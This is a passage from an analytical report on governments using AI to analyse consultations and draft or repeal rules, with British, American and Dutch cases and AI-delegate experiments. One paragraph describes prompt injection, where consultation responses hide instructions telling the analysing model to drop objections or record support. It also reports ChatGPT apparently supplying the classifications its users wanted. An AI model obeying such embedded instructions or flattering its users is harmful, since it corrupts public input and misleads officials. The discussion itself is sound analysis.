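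The search for golden insights should catch some of these points, and because the software reads every response, it may find objections that a person reading a sample would miss. But checking a sample is a poor way to find out what the software missed. Reviewers can easily delete a rare theme it has suggested, but they can add a missed one only if they happen to read a response that contains it. CAT's live recall of 0.90 for rare themes is therefore weak evidence of how many it overlooked. The evaluation also doesn't test whether rare views appear in the written report, where officials have the most freedom to leave them out.

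The department didn't find that CAT misreads people who write in non-standard English, as some people worry it will. It compared CAT's accuracy across age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, using 3,612 answers from about 1,200 people, and these characteristics explained almost none of the variation. Accuracy was very slightly lower for people whose main language wasn't English, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. It was up to three percentage points higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents.

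This is less reassuring than it sounds. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people complete surveys for money, so they were probably comfortable with written English and computers. Only seven had no formal qualifications, and only 11 were 70 or older. The test also covered only the assignment of themes, so it would not have detected a concern particular to one group that the software left out when it drew up the list. The department cites a 2025 study by Ashwin and colleagues, which found that language models' errors in coding interviews did vary with the characteristics of the person interviewed, although not in a consistent direction.

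### How an accurate summary can hide opposition

A summary could be misleading even if every response were labelled correctly. Suppose a council proposes to charge drivers for entering the town centre and receives 1,000 responses, each giving one reason.

| Reason | Responses | View of the charge | Neutral theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will reduce pollution | 250 | For | Air quality |
| It will push traffic and fumes into side streets | 350 | Against | Air quality |
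| It will raise money for buses | 150 | For | Bus services |
| The buses are too poor to be an alternative | 250 | Against | Bus services |

Opponents outnumber supporters by 600 to 400. If an analyst merges the reasons into neutral themes, air quality comes first with 60%. The council could then announce that air quality was the public's leading concern and that the charge would improve it. The first claim is true and the second might be, but most of the people who mentioned air quality thought the charge would make it worse.

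Leaving out a reason can have the same effect. Suppose in another consultation 300 people support the charge, 250 support it only if the council improves the buses first, and 450 oppose it. The council can truthfully report that 55% were in favour. But if it has no plan to improve the buses, only 30% support what it plans to do.

Consult's themes are worded neutrally for good reason, since a theme called "the charge is unfair" would prejudge the matter and exclude people who think it is fair. The software also records whether each answer agrees with the proposal, so officials could easily publish the split within each theme. CAT can also produce separate lists for supporters and opponents. In the early test, Consult's classification of answers as for or against matched the senior adviser's only about 85% of the time, roughly as often as the human coders' did. The split would therefore be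 approximate, but still much more informative than the theme alone.

### What happened in the water review

In October 2024 the government asked Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to lead an independent commission on regulating the water industry in England and Wales. The terms of reference, *Independent commission on the water sector regulatory system* (2024), excluded nationalisation on the grounds of its high cost, the delay it would cause and a lack of evidence that it would improve matters. The commission invited evidence from the public four months later.

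The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through campaigns by organisations such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. Consult analysed only some of the responses, although the press release gives the impression that it analysed them all. Policy experts read the long submissions from companies, regulators and charities. The commission also excluded 970 identical emails and 3,176 answers to a separate campaign survey from its main analysis, because they didn't follow its questions. Many of the remaining respondents mainly ticked boxes.

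Although nationalisation wasn't under consideration, it was the most common theme in the written answers to at least 11 questions. For most of those questions, the figures cover only people who ticked "other" and explained why, so they don't show how popular nationalisation was overall. On support for vulnerable customers, for example, 41% of these explanations mentioned it, but only 2,973 of the 41,672 people who answered the question gave one. The published list also doesn't show whether people supported or opposed nationalisation, though most presumably supported it.

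After the final report came out in July 2025, the environment secretary, Steve Reed, told journalists that nationalisation would have cost £100 billion, according to his department's figures (New Statesman, 2025). The terms of reference had already mentioned the cost, so he wasn't inventing a reason after the event. The government openly ruled out an option, as Macron did when he refused to restore the wealth tax. Consult also made the restriction more visible by showing how often people had ignored it.

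The press release says Consult helped speed up the government's decision to abolish Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator. When asked how to change the system of regulators, 40% of 16,945 respondents called for stronger enforcement powers, the most common theme. The government could have cited this as a reason to give Ofwat more powers or to replace it with something stronger. Abolishing Ofwat wasn't among the five most common themes. The government didn't claim that the public had demanded abolition, but it could easily have used such a broad theme to support that claim.

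Outsiders can't check how the tool assigned the themes without the original answers. In a parliamentary reply reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission* page, the government said it was up to the commission whether to publish them. The Scottish Government was more open and published individual responses to its cosmetic procedures consultation where people had consented, as its *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* (2024) shows. However, it sometimes combined the reasons people gave in the consultation with views from other correspondence, which makes its account harder to trace.

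The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* shows that ministers announced a bill in May 2025, before they published their analysis of the responses. The order of these dates doesn't show that ministers decided without considering the responses, because the consultation had closed in February and officials had three months to read them. The government had also told people from the start that it intended to regulate and wanted their views on how.

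### What English law requires

Public bodies in England have no general duty to consult, but any consultation they hold must be fair. The basic rules come from a 1985 case in which parents challenged Brent council's plans for local schools. The judge accepted four requirements that the parents' barrister, Stephen Sedley, had proposed. These are now known as the Gunning principles, after one of the parents.

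1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
3. It must allow enough time for this.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it makes its decision.

The first and fourth principles are meant to prevent something very close to post-rationalisation. An authority may still start with a preference, and can even consult on a single option, as long as it is willing to change its mind. The fourth principle also doesn't require it to do what most people want. This makes a breach hard to prove, because an authority that has considered an objection and rejected it can look much like one that never took it seriously.

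The Supreme Court endorsed the principles in 2014, in a case about Haringey council. The council had consulted on reducing help with council tax for poorer residents after the government cut its funding. It implied that there was no other way to make up the shortfall, although it could have raised council tax, cut services or used its reserves. The court ruled that the consultation was unfair because the council should have mentioned these options and explained why it had rejected them. An AI tool that sorted the answers accurately would not have solved this problem, because the fault was in what the council told residents before they answered.

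In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers can rely on officials' summaries rather than read every response themselves. But it also held that a minister doesn't legally know something just because an official does. If a summary leaves out a point that the minister is obliged to consider, the decision may be unlawful. The same reasoning ought to apply to a summary written with AI, even if the model processed the missing point or a spreadsheet contained it.

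The number of people who make a point also counts for less in law than it does in the tools' analysis. In 2018 the High Court found that London's policing authority had acted unlawfully in deciding to close Wimbledon police station, because it hadn't conscientiously considered a resident's argument from the consultation. One person's argument can therefore matter as much in law as a theme that appears in thousands of responses, so departments have a legal reason, as well as a democratic one, to take care over rare points.

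### What a court could learn from an AI analysis

No English court appears to have ruled on an AI analysis of consultation responses, but DSIT's transparency record for Consult acknowledges "legal and process-based concerns" about using AI while making sure that officials properly read and consider every response. The record also says that Consult has no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions, and that people should take complaints to the department running the consultation.

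In some ways, an AI analysis could give a court more evidence to examine than a manual one. CAT records how the models produced and merged the themes, and reviewers add comments explaining their changes. If the department kept these records, a court could compare the theme lists from before and after the review and ask why an official had deleted an objection. The files might also contain a draft decision that officials wrote before running the analysis. English courts, like American ones, are wary of reasons that an authority first gives after someone challenges its decision.

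The reasons the models give for their choices are less helpful. They could help a judge find a response that the software misclassified, but the experiments on chain of thought showed that they aren't reliable evidence of why it made the mistake. Even a perfect record of the analysis can't show what the minister thought about it, so a court would still need the advice that officials gave the minister and evidence that the minister was open to persuasion.

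Someone also has to know enough to bring a case, and judicial review is expensive and has short deadlines. When the Department for Transport published its evaluation of CAT, the tool was already in use but its official transparency record was still "forthcoming". Without published themes, deletions and responses, a person whose argument had been left out would have little reason to suspect it.

A decision may stand even after a successful legal challenge. The Supreme Court declared Haringey's consultation unlawful but didn't order the council to repeat it. Since 2015, courts have generally had to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. The rule stops people from overturning decisions on technicalities, but it also lets an authority that had firmly made up its mind argue that a better consultation would have made no difference.

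### When AI writes the responses

People responding to consultations can use AI too. Repetitive wording helped officials spot the bots in the vaping consultation, but this method will become less useful because a language model can easily write thousands of letters that make the same argument in different words. Software that sorts responses by theme wouldn't necessarily detect them either, since it would correctly assign them all to the same theme.

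How much this matters depends on what officials do with the counts. The Department for Transport tells its staff that respondents choose to take part and so don't represent the public, and that a more common theme isn't necessarily more important. It prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. If officials follow this advice, a thousand copies of an argument should have little more influence than one. But DSIT describes the ranking of themes as "the key driver of policy recommendations". If departments use Consult that way, anyone who can submit large numbers of plausible letters can influence the result.

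Flooding a consultation with AI-written responses also gives officials a reason to disregard responses they don't like. They have long been somewhat cautious about organised campaigns. The water commission reasonably warned that the surveys by Organise and 38 Degrees had mainly reached those groups' supporters and might not reflect wider opinion, but it still analysed them. Now that AI can write responses, an official could also question whether the respondents existed, or whether they meant what they sent.

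Many AI-written responses will come from real people. Someone who finds writing difficult, or whose English is poor, may ask a chatbot to turn a few notes into a formal objection. Her view is as genuine as that of a company that pays a consultant to write its submission. An official who excluded everything that looked machine-written would reject her response but keep the company's. The official might also apply this rule only to responses that opposed the policy. Checks on identity are fairer than checks on style because they test whether a real person sent the response, but they may deter people who are afraid to criticise the government under their own names.

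A malicious response could also include instructions telling the model to ignore other objections or to record support for a proposal, which security researchers call prompt injection. The Department for Transport says it is testing CAT against such attacks. In Nesta's discussions of Consult, more than three-quarters of participants were still concerned about manipulation of the model after hearing how the developers planned to prevent it.

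The fourth Gunning principle limits how far officials can discount AI-written submissions. They can reasonably ignore the number of letters if they have evidence that a few people generated them. But an argument about flood risk or disabled access may be correct whoever or whatever wrote it, and if a genuine respondent has made the same point, officials still have to consider it.

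## AI in American rulemaking and the legal bar on reasons supplied afterwards

American federal agencies have a stricter duty to respond than British departments do. Before they make, change or repeal most regulations, they must publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and answer the significant ones in writing.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out this process, known as notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule, with its reasons and the main data behind it, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. People usually have 30 to 60 days to comment, and the agency posts most of the comments online. It then publishes a final rule with a long preamble that explains the decision and answers the comments that could have changed it. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

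Agencies must also give reasons for repealing rules. In 1981 the Reagan administration scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. The ruling matters here because the most ambitious plans for AI in rulemaking have been to repeal rules.

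An agency doesn't have to do what most commenters want. The Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) made it easier to dismiss career officials in jobs that influence policy. The office received 40,500 comments, about 94% of them opposed to the rule, and adopted it anyway. President Trump had ordered the office to pursue this policy on his first day back in office, three months before it published the proposal. American law generally allows this. Ascher and Lewis write in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that a court can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind", but they know of no challenger who has proved it.

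### Plans and confirmed uses since 2025

Agencies used software to sort public comments long before 2025. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. Since 2025 the Trump administration has also tried to use AI to choose which rules to repeal and to write the replacements.

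The largest plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk led. In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained slides about a "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool". According to the passage that Public Citizen reproduces, the tool would examine about 200,000 regulations and find those that no law required. DOGE expected to eliminate half of them by January 2026. The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* quotes the slides as claiming that the tool had already completed "decisions" on 1,083 sections of regulation in a trial at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. Repealing any of those sections would still have required a published rule.

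Documents released since then describe SweetREX, a tool that DOGE presented to HUD staff in the summer of 2025. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that the tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each regulation, and that agency staff would make the final decision. But elimination was "the default case" in the instructions, and staff who disagreed had to record their reasons in a spreadsheet, so agreeing would have taken less work. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that the developers programmed SweetREX to look for rules that imposed costs on businesses, limited innovation or used racial classifications.

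DOGE also estimated that SweetREX would cut the time to review 100,000 comments from 36 hours to 2.4. The 36 hours supposedly needed for human review works out at 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks, even for urgent rules.

DOGE missed its January 2026 target. Ascher and Lewis wrote that the large number of repeals expected had not reached the White House office that reviews regulations. HUD's public list of its AI systems doesn't include SweetREX, and a person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that nobody could tell from them whether the tool had led to any rule. The evidence from HUD therefore shows that officials used AI to look for rules to cut, but not that they repealed any as a result.

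The Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write rules. According to a January 2026 ProPublica report, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted drafts in 20 minutes and rules ready for White House review within 30 days. He told colleagues that they didn't need "a very good rule", only one that was "good enough". In the demonstration, Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text.

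An anonymous staff member said that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. ProPublica didn't identify the rule, so outsiders can't examine it. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the government doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one called it marketing. The plan is well documented, but the staff member's account is the only evidence that anyone has carried it out.

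There is better evidence that agencies use AI to process comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) excerpts an August Bloomberg report, which found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using generative AI to judge whether each commenter supported a proposal, opposed it or was neutral. The Department of Transportation said in its AI plans that it was using AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Sorting comments by sentiment has limited legal use, because an agency has to answer arguments, and a count of supporters and opponents doesn't identify them.

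Other agencies may have done less than they announced. The Environmental Protection Agency says it will use AI to help sort comments under human supervision, but National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found the agency's adoption of AI "more aspirational than real". *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations for repeal and draft the documents. The tool's existence doesn't show that the Treasury has used it to repeal a rule.

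### Reasons that come too late

American courts have restricted after-the-fact reasons since *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943, which held that an agency's decision must be judged on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, because it believed that earlier court decisions on managers' duties forbade this. The Supreme Court found that they did not. The SEC's lawyers then argued that its experience of reorganisations justified the order anyway, but the Court refused to consider this argument because the SEC hadn't relied on it when it made the decision.

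The Court applied the same principle in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The department had ended a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay and work, saying the programme was illegal. A judge found this explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to improve it. A new secretary then wrote a memo defending the decision, partly on new policy grounds. The Supreme Court disregarded the new grounds by five votes to four. The secretary could have made a new decision for new reasons, but she had chosen to defend the old one and could only elaborate on its original reasons. The Court found those inadequate because the department hadn't considered ending the right to work while keeping the protection from deportation, or how much people relied on the programme.

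An agency that loses on these grounds can usually try again. After *Chenery*, the SEC reached the same result based on its own experience, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld it. The main burden on the agency is the time and labour of producing another decision, which AI drafting could greatly reduce.

Under *Chenery* and *Regents*, a decision also dates from when the agency announced it, not from when officials made up their minds. If officials decide privately in March, find a justification in April and publish both in October, the justification counts as the agency's reason at the time of the decision, so neither case bars it.

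### The census case

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) covers some reasons that officials invent before they announce a decision. In March 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But emails and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question since early 2017 and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. Officials at the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security initially declined, and the Justice Department made the request only after Ross had spoken to the attorney general.

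Chief Justice John Roberts concluded for a majority of five that the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived". The Court also held that the evidence could have supported a decision to ask about citizenship, so Ross lost only because of the false explanation. The administration dropped the question as the deadline for printing the forms approached.

This is the closest American law comes to a ban on post-rationalisation, but it is narrow. The Court accepted that officials may arrive with a preferred policy and may have unstated political reasons. Judges normally examine only the administrative record, the material the agency considered, and don't question officials about their thinking without a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". In the census case, Ross admitted in a memo three months after the announcement that he had begun considering the question long before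 the Justice Department asked for it. The challengers got further largely because of that admission, and might never have obtained the emails without it.

### A repeal from start to finish

Suppose a rule requires long-distance buses to have emergency lighting. On 1 March, after meeting bus companies, a senior official tells two colleagues that the rule must be repealed. An agency lawyer asks a language model for the strongest case for repeal. The model generates five arguments, and she picks the claim that few passengers have died in the dark, because it is easiest to support with figures. The agency publishes its proposal in May.

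The agency receives 20,000 comments, and software labels 17,000 of them as opposed. In one comment, a fire investigator points out that the agency's accident database leaves out fires on parked buses. The lawyer tells the model to answer every significant comment and defend the repeal. The agency publishes the final rule in October, and a passengers' group sues.

| Trace | Would the court normally see it? |
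|---|---|
| The proposal, the final rule and the replies to comments | Yes |
| The accident figures | Yes, because the agency has to disclose the data it relied on |
| The investigator's comment | Yes, and so can the public |
| The official's remark on 1 March | No, unless someone wrote it down and it came out later |
| The lawyer's two prompts | Probably not, because agencies usually treat internal deliberation as privileged |
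| The four arguments she rejected | Probably not, for the same reason |
| The software's labels and summaries of the comments | Unclear, and it may depend on how far officials relied on them |

If the replies don't address fires on parked buses, the group has a good chance of winning without proving anything about motives. It would also have a strong case if the model had cited a study that doesn't exist. But if the model replies that passengers can leave a parked bus more easily, and cites real evidence, the repeal would probably survive, even though nothing in the 20,000 comments could have changed the outcome. *Chenery* and *Regents* don't help the group because the model produced the reason in time, and most of the evidence the group would need to use the census case is in the rows that the court wouldn't see.

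The group might have another argument if the official read only a summary of the comments. Ascher and Lewis cite a federal appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. A summary from a model told to defend the repeal could well be skewed, but the group would first have to obtain the summary.

Ascher and Lewis also say of the second prompt that even an opinionated official can change her mind, whereas someone can instruct a model never to concede anything. Before AI, a civil servant answering the investigator might have realised he was right and told her boss. If the model writes the reply and she only checks the grammar, the objection may never reach anyone with the power to act on it. The public would lose influence this way even if everyone at the agency acted in good faith.

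### Could the prompts become evidence?

Courts already require an agency that bases a rule on a computer model, such as one that predicts pollution, to disclose the model's assumptions and methods. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher suggests that the public could use this principle to request AI prompts, outputs and details of how staff checked them, but accepts that it may not cover every use of AI.

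The principle applies most naturally when AI supplies facts or predictions. It is harder to apply to drafting, because an agency could say that its written explanation contains all its reasons and that it doesn't matter who or what wrote them. A challenger could reply that asking an AI for the strongest case for repeal shows that the agency had already reached its conclusion. But a careful official might ask for the strongest case on each side before deciding, so the date of the prompt and any request for the opposing case would matter as much as the prompt's wording.

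Private contractors develop much of the AI that agencies use. An article in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, warns that the transparency expected of rulemaking may conflict with government procurement, which favours quick commercial deals that often lack thorough transparency audits.

### The humanities grants ruling

A case about grants gives the clearest view so far of how American officials used AI to justify a decision. In April 2025 DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 awards by the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) ruled on 7 May that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

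On 12 March 2025, the day two DOGE employees first met NEH's leaders, one of the employees circulated a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years with about $322 million still unspent. NEH staff had already checked the agency's grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The other employee, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant in which the staff had found no link. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested an answer of under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI or consult the applications. ChatGPT classified a project on the history of the plastics industry's influence on city regulations as related to DEI.

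The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, didn't know that ChatGPT had produced the explanations. He objected to cancelling grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but told Fox it was "your decision". DOGE ignored the objection and sent the cancellation letters in McDonald's name.

The officials' conduct is much stronger evidence of post-rationalisation than any motives ChatGPT may have had. The list of targets came first, Fox testified that he was looking for more grants to cancel, and DOGE overrode McDonald when he pointed out weak explanations. The exercise was still a screening in form, because the question allowed ChatGPT to answer no. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what the users wanted and supplied it. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it by running the same descriptions with a differently worded question.

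The government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts the court's reply that DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, so the classifications were "the Government's own". In a rulemaking case, the same approach would stop an agency from blaming a model for bad reasons, but it might also let the agency take credit for good reasons that no official had thought of.

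A district court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one didn't concern rulemaking. The challengers also had access to emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, which they would rarely get in an ordinary challenge to a rule. Still, the case shows that using AI can leave evidence that a conversation between two officials would not. If Fox had read the descriptions and decided without AI, the judge would have had no prompt to quote.

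### Does AI help the agency or its critics?

AI makes it easier to document a pretext. Officials who build a false case by hand need lawyers, economists and technical experts, any of whom might object, resign or talk to a journalist. Ross's staff had to approach other departments, and those contacts became evidence against him. A model can produce several respectable arguments in minutes without any of these people knowing the real reason. The Department of Transportation has also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people are left to object.

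The number of rules also matters, because courts review only the rules that someone challenges, and a group that can afford three lawsuits a year can't do much about 30 weakly reasoned repeals. Zerzan told his colleagues that they were "flooding the zone". But speed can backfire. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Philip Wallach of the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute says that judges could strike down rules if agencies cut corners. When a repeal fails in court, the old regulation stays in force.

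There is a good case for using AI more carefully. An agency can lose in court because it overlooked one important comment among thousands, and a model might find that comment. Ascher's *First Principles* essay suggests that models could identify weaknesses in a draft and set out competing views. Agencies could test models on old rulemakings and compare the results with the significant comments staff found. The essay expresses more doubt about relying on models for new comments, because checking that a summary is complete might take as much work as reading everything. The National Academy of Public Administration argues that AI could help people find the parts of a proposal that matter to them, and so write more useful comments.

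Outsiders can use the same tools. American agencies post most comments online, so a campaign group could use its own model to list every argument against a repeal and look for those the agency never answered. This is easier than the agency's task, because the agency has to deal with every significant point, while its critics may need only one that it missed, which they can check by hand. People who responded to Britain's water review couldn't do this, because the commission didn't publish their responses.

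This would also be a fairly good defence against the abuse that worries Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. He told the panel covered by Government Executive that officials could easily have a model ignore every comment that mentions race. If they did, anyone could still find the unanswered comments online. But comparing comments with replies can't expose an official who answers everything competently after deciding beforehand to change nothing. Critics need the internal documents to show that.

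Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, has sued four agencies to obtain their instructions to staff about AI and the inputs and outputs of the AI systems they used when reviewing comments or repealing rules. One of the four is the Office of Personnel Management, whose director has suggested using AI to summarise comments. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, had separately asked the office to disclose any prompts and outputs behind its civil service rule. Public records law exempts much internal deliberation, so even a court that orders the agencies to search their files may let them withhold the prompts that would show whether a decision came before the reasons given for it.

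## AI agents that deliberate in place of citizens

The consultations in France, Taiwan, Britain and the United States all began with something people had written or voted on. An AI stand-in can contribute to a discussion that the person it represents has never heard of, and some represent no specific person.

| Stand-in | Source of its views | Can the people it represents correct it? |
|---|---|---|
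| Delegate | Instructions from a real person who chose to use it | Yes |
| Digital twin | Interviews with a person or group, or records about them | Only if the builder asks them |
| Simulated public | Invented people who match population statistics | No, because they don't exist |

Researchers don't always distinguish between these three. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) uses "proxy citizens" for stand-ins that represent individuals or groups, but its example is a method that generates opinions from demographic and personality traits. An official could describe using any of the three as hearing from citizens, though only a delegate has an owner who can object.

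### How Habermolt represents its users

Habermolt is a public website where AI delegates deliberate. When the paper *Habermolt* appeared in May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

A new user chats with her agent, which saves whatever seems important about her values in a text file called its memory. She sets how often it should look for deliberations to join. Each time, a language model goes through the open deliberations, picks those the memory seems to cover well enough, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences in her name. It is instructed not to hedge, and to admit when the memory gives no clear position. She needn't be present or know that her agent has taken part. If she instead sends the agent to a particular deliberation, it first interviews her about the topic.

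Each agent can read all the opinions and propose a group statement if an important position seems to be missing, but the agents don't argue with one another. Every agent then ranks the statements, and the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, determines the winner. There are no rounds, so when an agent adds a statement, the software places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents next check in, and recalculates the winner. The leading statement at any moment may therefore depend partly on placeholder rankings.

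A user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement her agent wrote. Once a week she receives an email about one of the agent's recent actions. Another language model compares those actions with the memory and picks the one that seems most likely to misrepresent her. This check can't catch a mistake in the memory, because an opinion that repeats the mistake will match the memory.

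### What the evaluation of Habermolt found

The researchers measured how alike the opinions in each deliberation were, because they had no direct measure of whether the agents represented their users faithfully. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. Opinions from agents that users ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747).

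This suggests that the agents often defaulted to what a language model tends to write about a subject. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only 33 of the opinions followed an interview, people who complete one may have more distinctive views, and opinions can also be similar because people agree.

To test how well the site combines opinions, the researchers compared its method with nine others on ten deliberations. Two language models judged how often each method's statement represented participants better than a simple baseline did. They also scored each statement from 1 to 5 on how close it was to a policy someone could carry out.

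| Method | Preferred to the baseline (each judge) | Practicality (each judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's rankings | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

*Habermolt* concludes that statements everyone recognises as their own tend to be vague, and that some people don't recognise more specific statements as theirs. This is plausible, but the two judges disagreed so widely about the specific statements that the size of the trade-off is very uncertain. Both judges also worked from the agents' profiles and opinions without consulting the users, so they would have missed any misunderstanding already in that material.

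Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but the few complaints show that the agents did get things wrong. One agent had called AI "essential" infrastructure when its user wanted "supporting". Another user complained, "I don't even know what this is saying". Correcting an agent's memory changes only its future opinions, so the user has to find and correct each earlier one herself. The site also has no way to distinguish a correction of the agent's mistake from a change in the user's view.

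People can easily stop checking their agents without deciding to. A delegate appeals to its owner because she doesn't have to read about every issue, but she has to do some of that reading to check what it wrote. If her agent joins ten deliberations a week, the weekly email covers one of its actions, and she would have to look up the rest. The number of participants keeps growing even if people stop checking, and a council could cite it as evidence of public involvement. *Habermolt* warns that agents could distort results while appearing to widen participation. The site is a research project and no official had to respond to its statements, so it offers no evidence about how a government would use them.

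### Digital citizens in Rotterdam

Rotterdam's officials have tried digital twins. *Filling the Empty Chair* (Blom, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a project with the city to keep residents' views present in policy meetings. The city had once reduced children's detailed ideas about the future of housing to three general recommendations. A digital representative that officials could question might preserve more of what people said.

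After testing whether the technology worked, Blom built representatives from the city's own documents about a playground. One was "Sophie", a 15-year-old who worked in a coffee shop and wanted somewhere to meet friends. Her profile also included statistics about local teenagers. But the documents mostly contained summaries, so Blom could hardly check whether Sophie reflected what residents had said or only what officials had written down. Blom then turned to a documentary about another neighbourhood. The area's manager recognised the characters, but said they were mostly the "usual suspects", the people whom officials already heard from.

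For the final version, Blom interviewed 12 young adults for about half an hour each and gave a language model the unedited transcripts. Four groups of around seven civil servants then chatted with the resulting characters individually before discussing new uses for the city's 39 neighbourhood hubs with them. When one group focused on social spaces, a character objected that some people needed somewhere quiet to work, and the civil servants adjusted their ideas. Blom thought the characters' answers generally matched the interviews, but said this needed systematic checking.

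The thesis concludes that rich interviews produced usable representatives and ordinary municipal documents didn't. That seems right, although Blom also changed the topic and improved the software between versions, so the interviews may not explain the whole difference. The officials knew the hubs but had little prior knowledge of this policy question, which might have made them more receptive than officials who had already chosen a policy.

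As operator, Blom set the agenda using categories from the interviews and decided when the representatives would speak in the group discussion. In a real meeting, someone with that control could keep an inconvenient representative quiet without changing what it would have said.

Many of the officials worried that the software would invent views to fill gaps, and that colleagues would stop going into neighbourhoods once they could consult a digital resident at their desks. One expected residents to react "very bad". Yet some wanted the software to do more. One official asked how to decide when all six perspectives counted equally, and another suggested that the digital representatives agree on a compromise before the officials responded. This would save time, but the officials would no longer see what the residents disagreed about.

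### How closely simulated publics resemble real ones

An operator can simulate a public without interviews by describing imaginary people, often using census data, and asking a language model to answer as each of them.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 640 simulated South Koreans with real answers to eight national survey questions. Within demographic groups, the simulated answers differed from the real ones by an average of 29 percentage points. The simulation was also no better than chance at showing which groups were more favourable to a policy, matching the direction of the real difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversing it in 51. All six models tested had similar problems.

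Much of what looked like persuasion in the simulated discussions didn't depend on anything the other agents had said. Agents responded to one another, gave reasons for both sides, and changed position 35 to 50% of the time. But when the researchers repeated the discussions without letting any agent see what the others had written, the groups ended up with nearly the same positions on average in five of the six models.

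Jang and colleagues built agents from the survey records of 498 real people connected with a 2017 deliberative poll on two South Korean nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. Survey records, like Rotterdam's documents, may contain too little information for this purpose.

Some scholars of deliberation nevertheless suggest using simulated discussions alongside real ones, to train facilitators or to introduce perspectives that a group lacks. In a new pandemic, a health official could generate a discussion of travel bans and quarantine within minutes, then ask the affected communities to comment on it within three days. These scholars reject leaving the decision to a simulation or using one as a full substitute for public deliberation.

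Jang and colleagues' results support one part of this proposal, that a simulation can suggest arguments officials haven't considered. But the same scholars suggest that local governments short of money could use simulations in place of advisory citizens' assemblies, which would in effect replace public deliberation. Even in the pandemic example, the simulation would set the terms of the discussion before anyone affected had spoken.

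### Rerunning a public until it agrees

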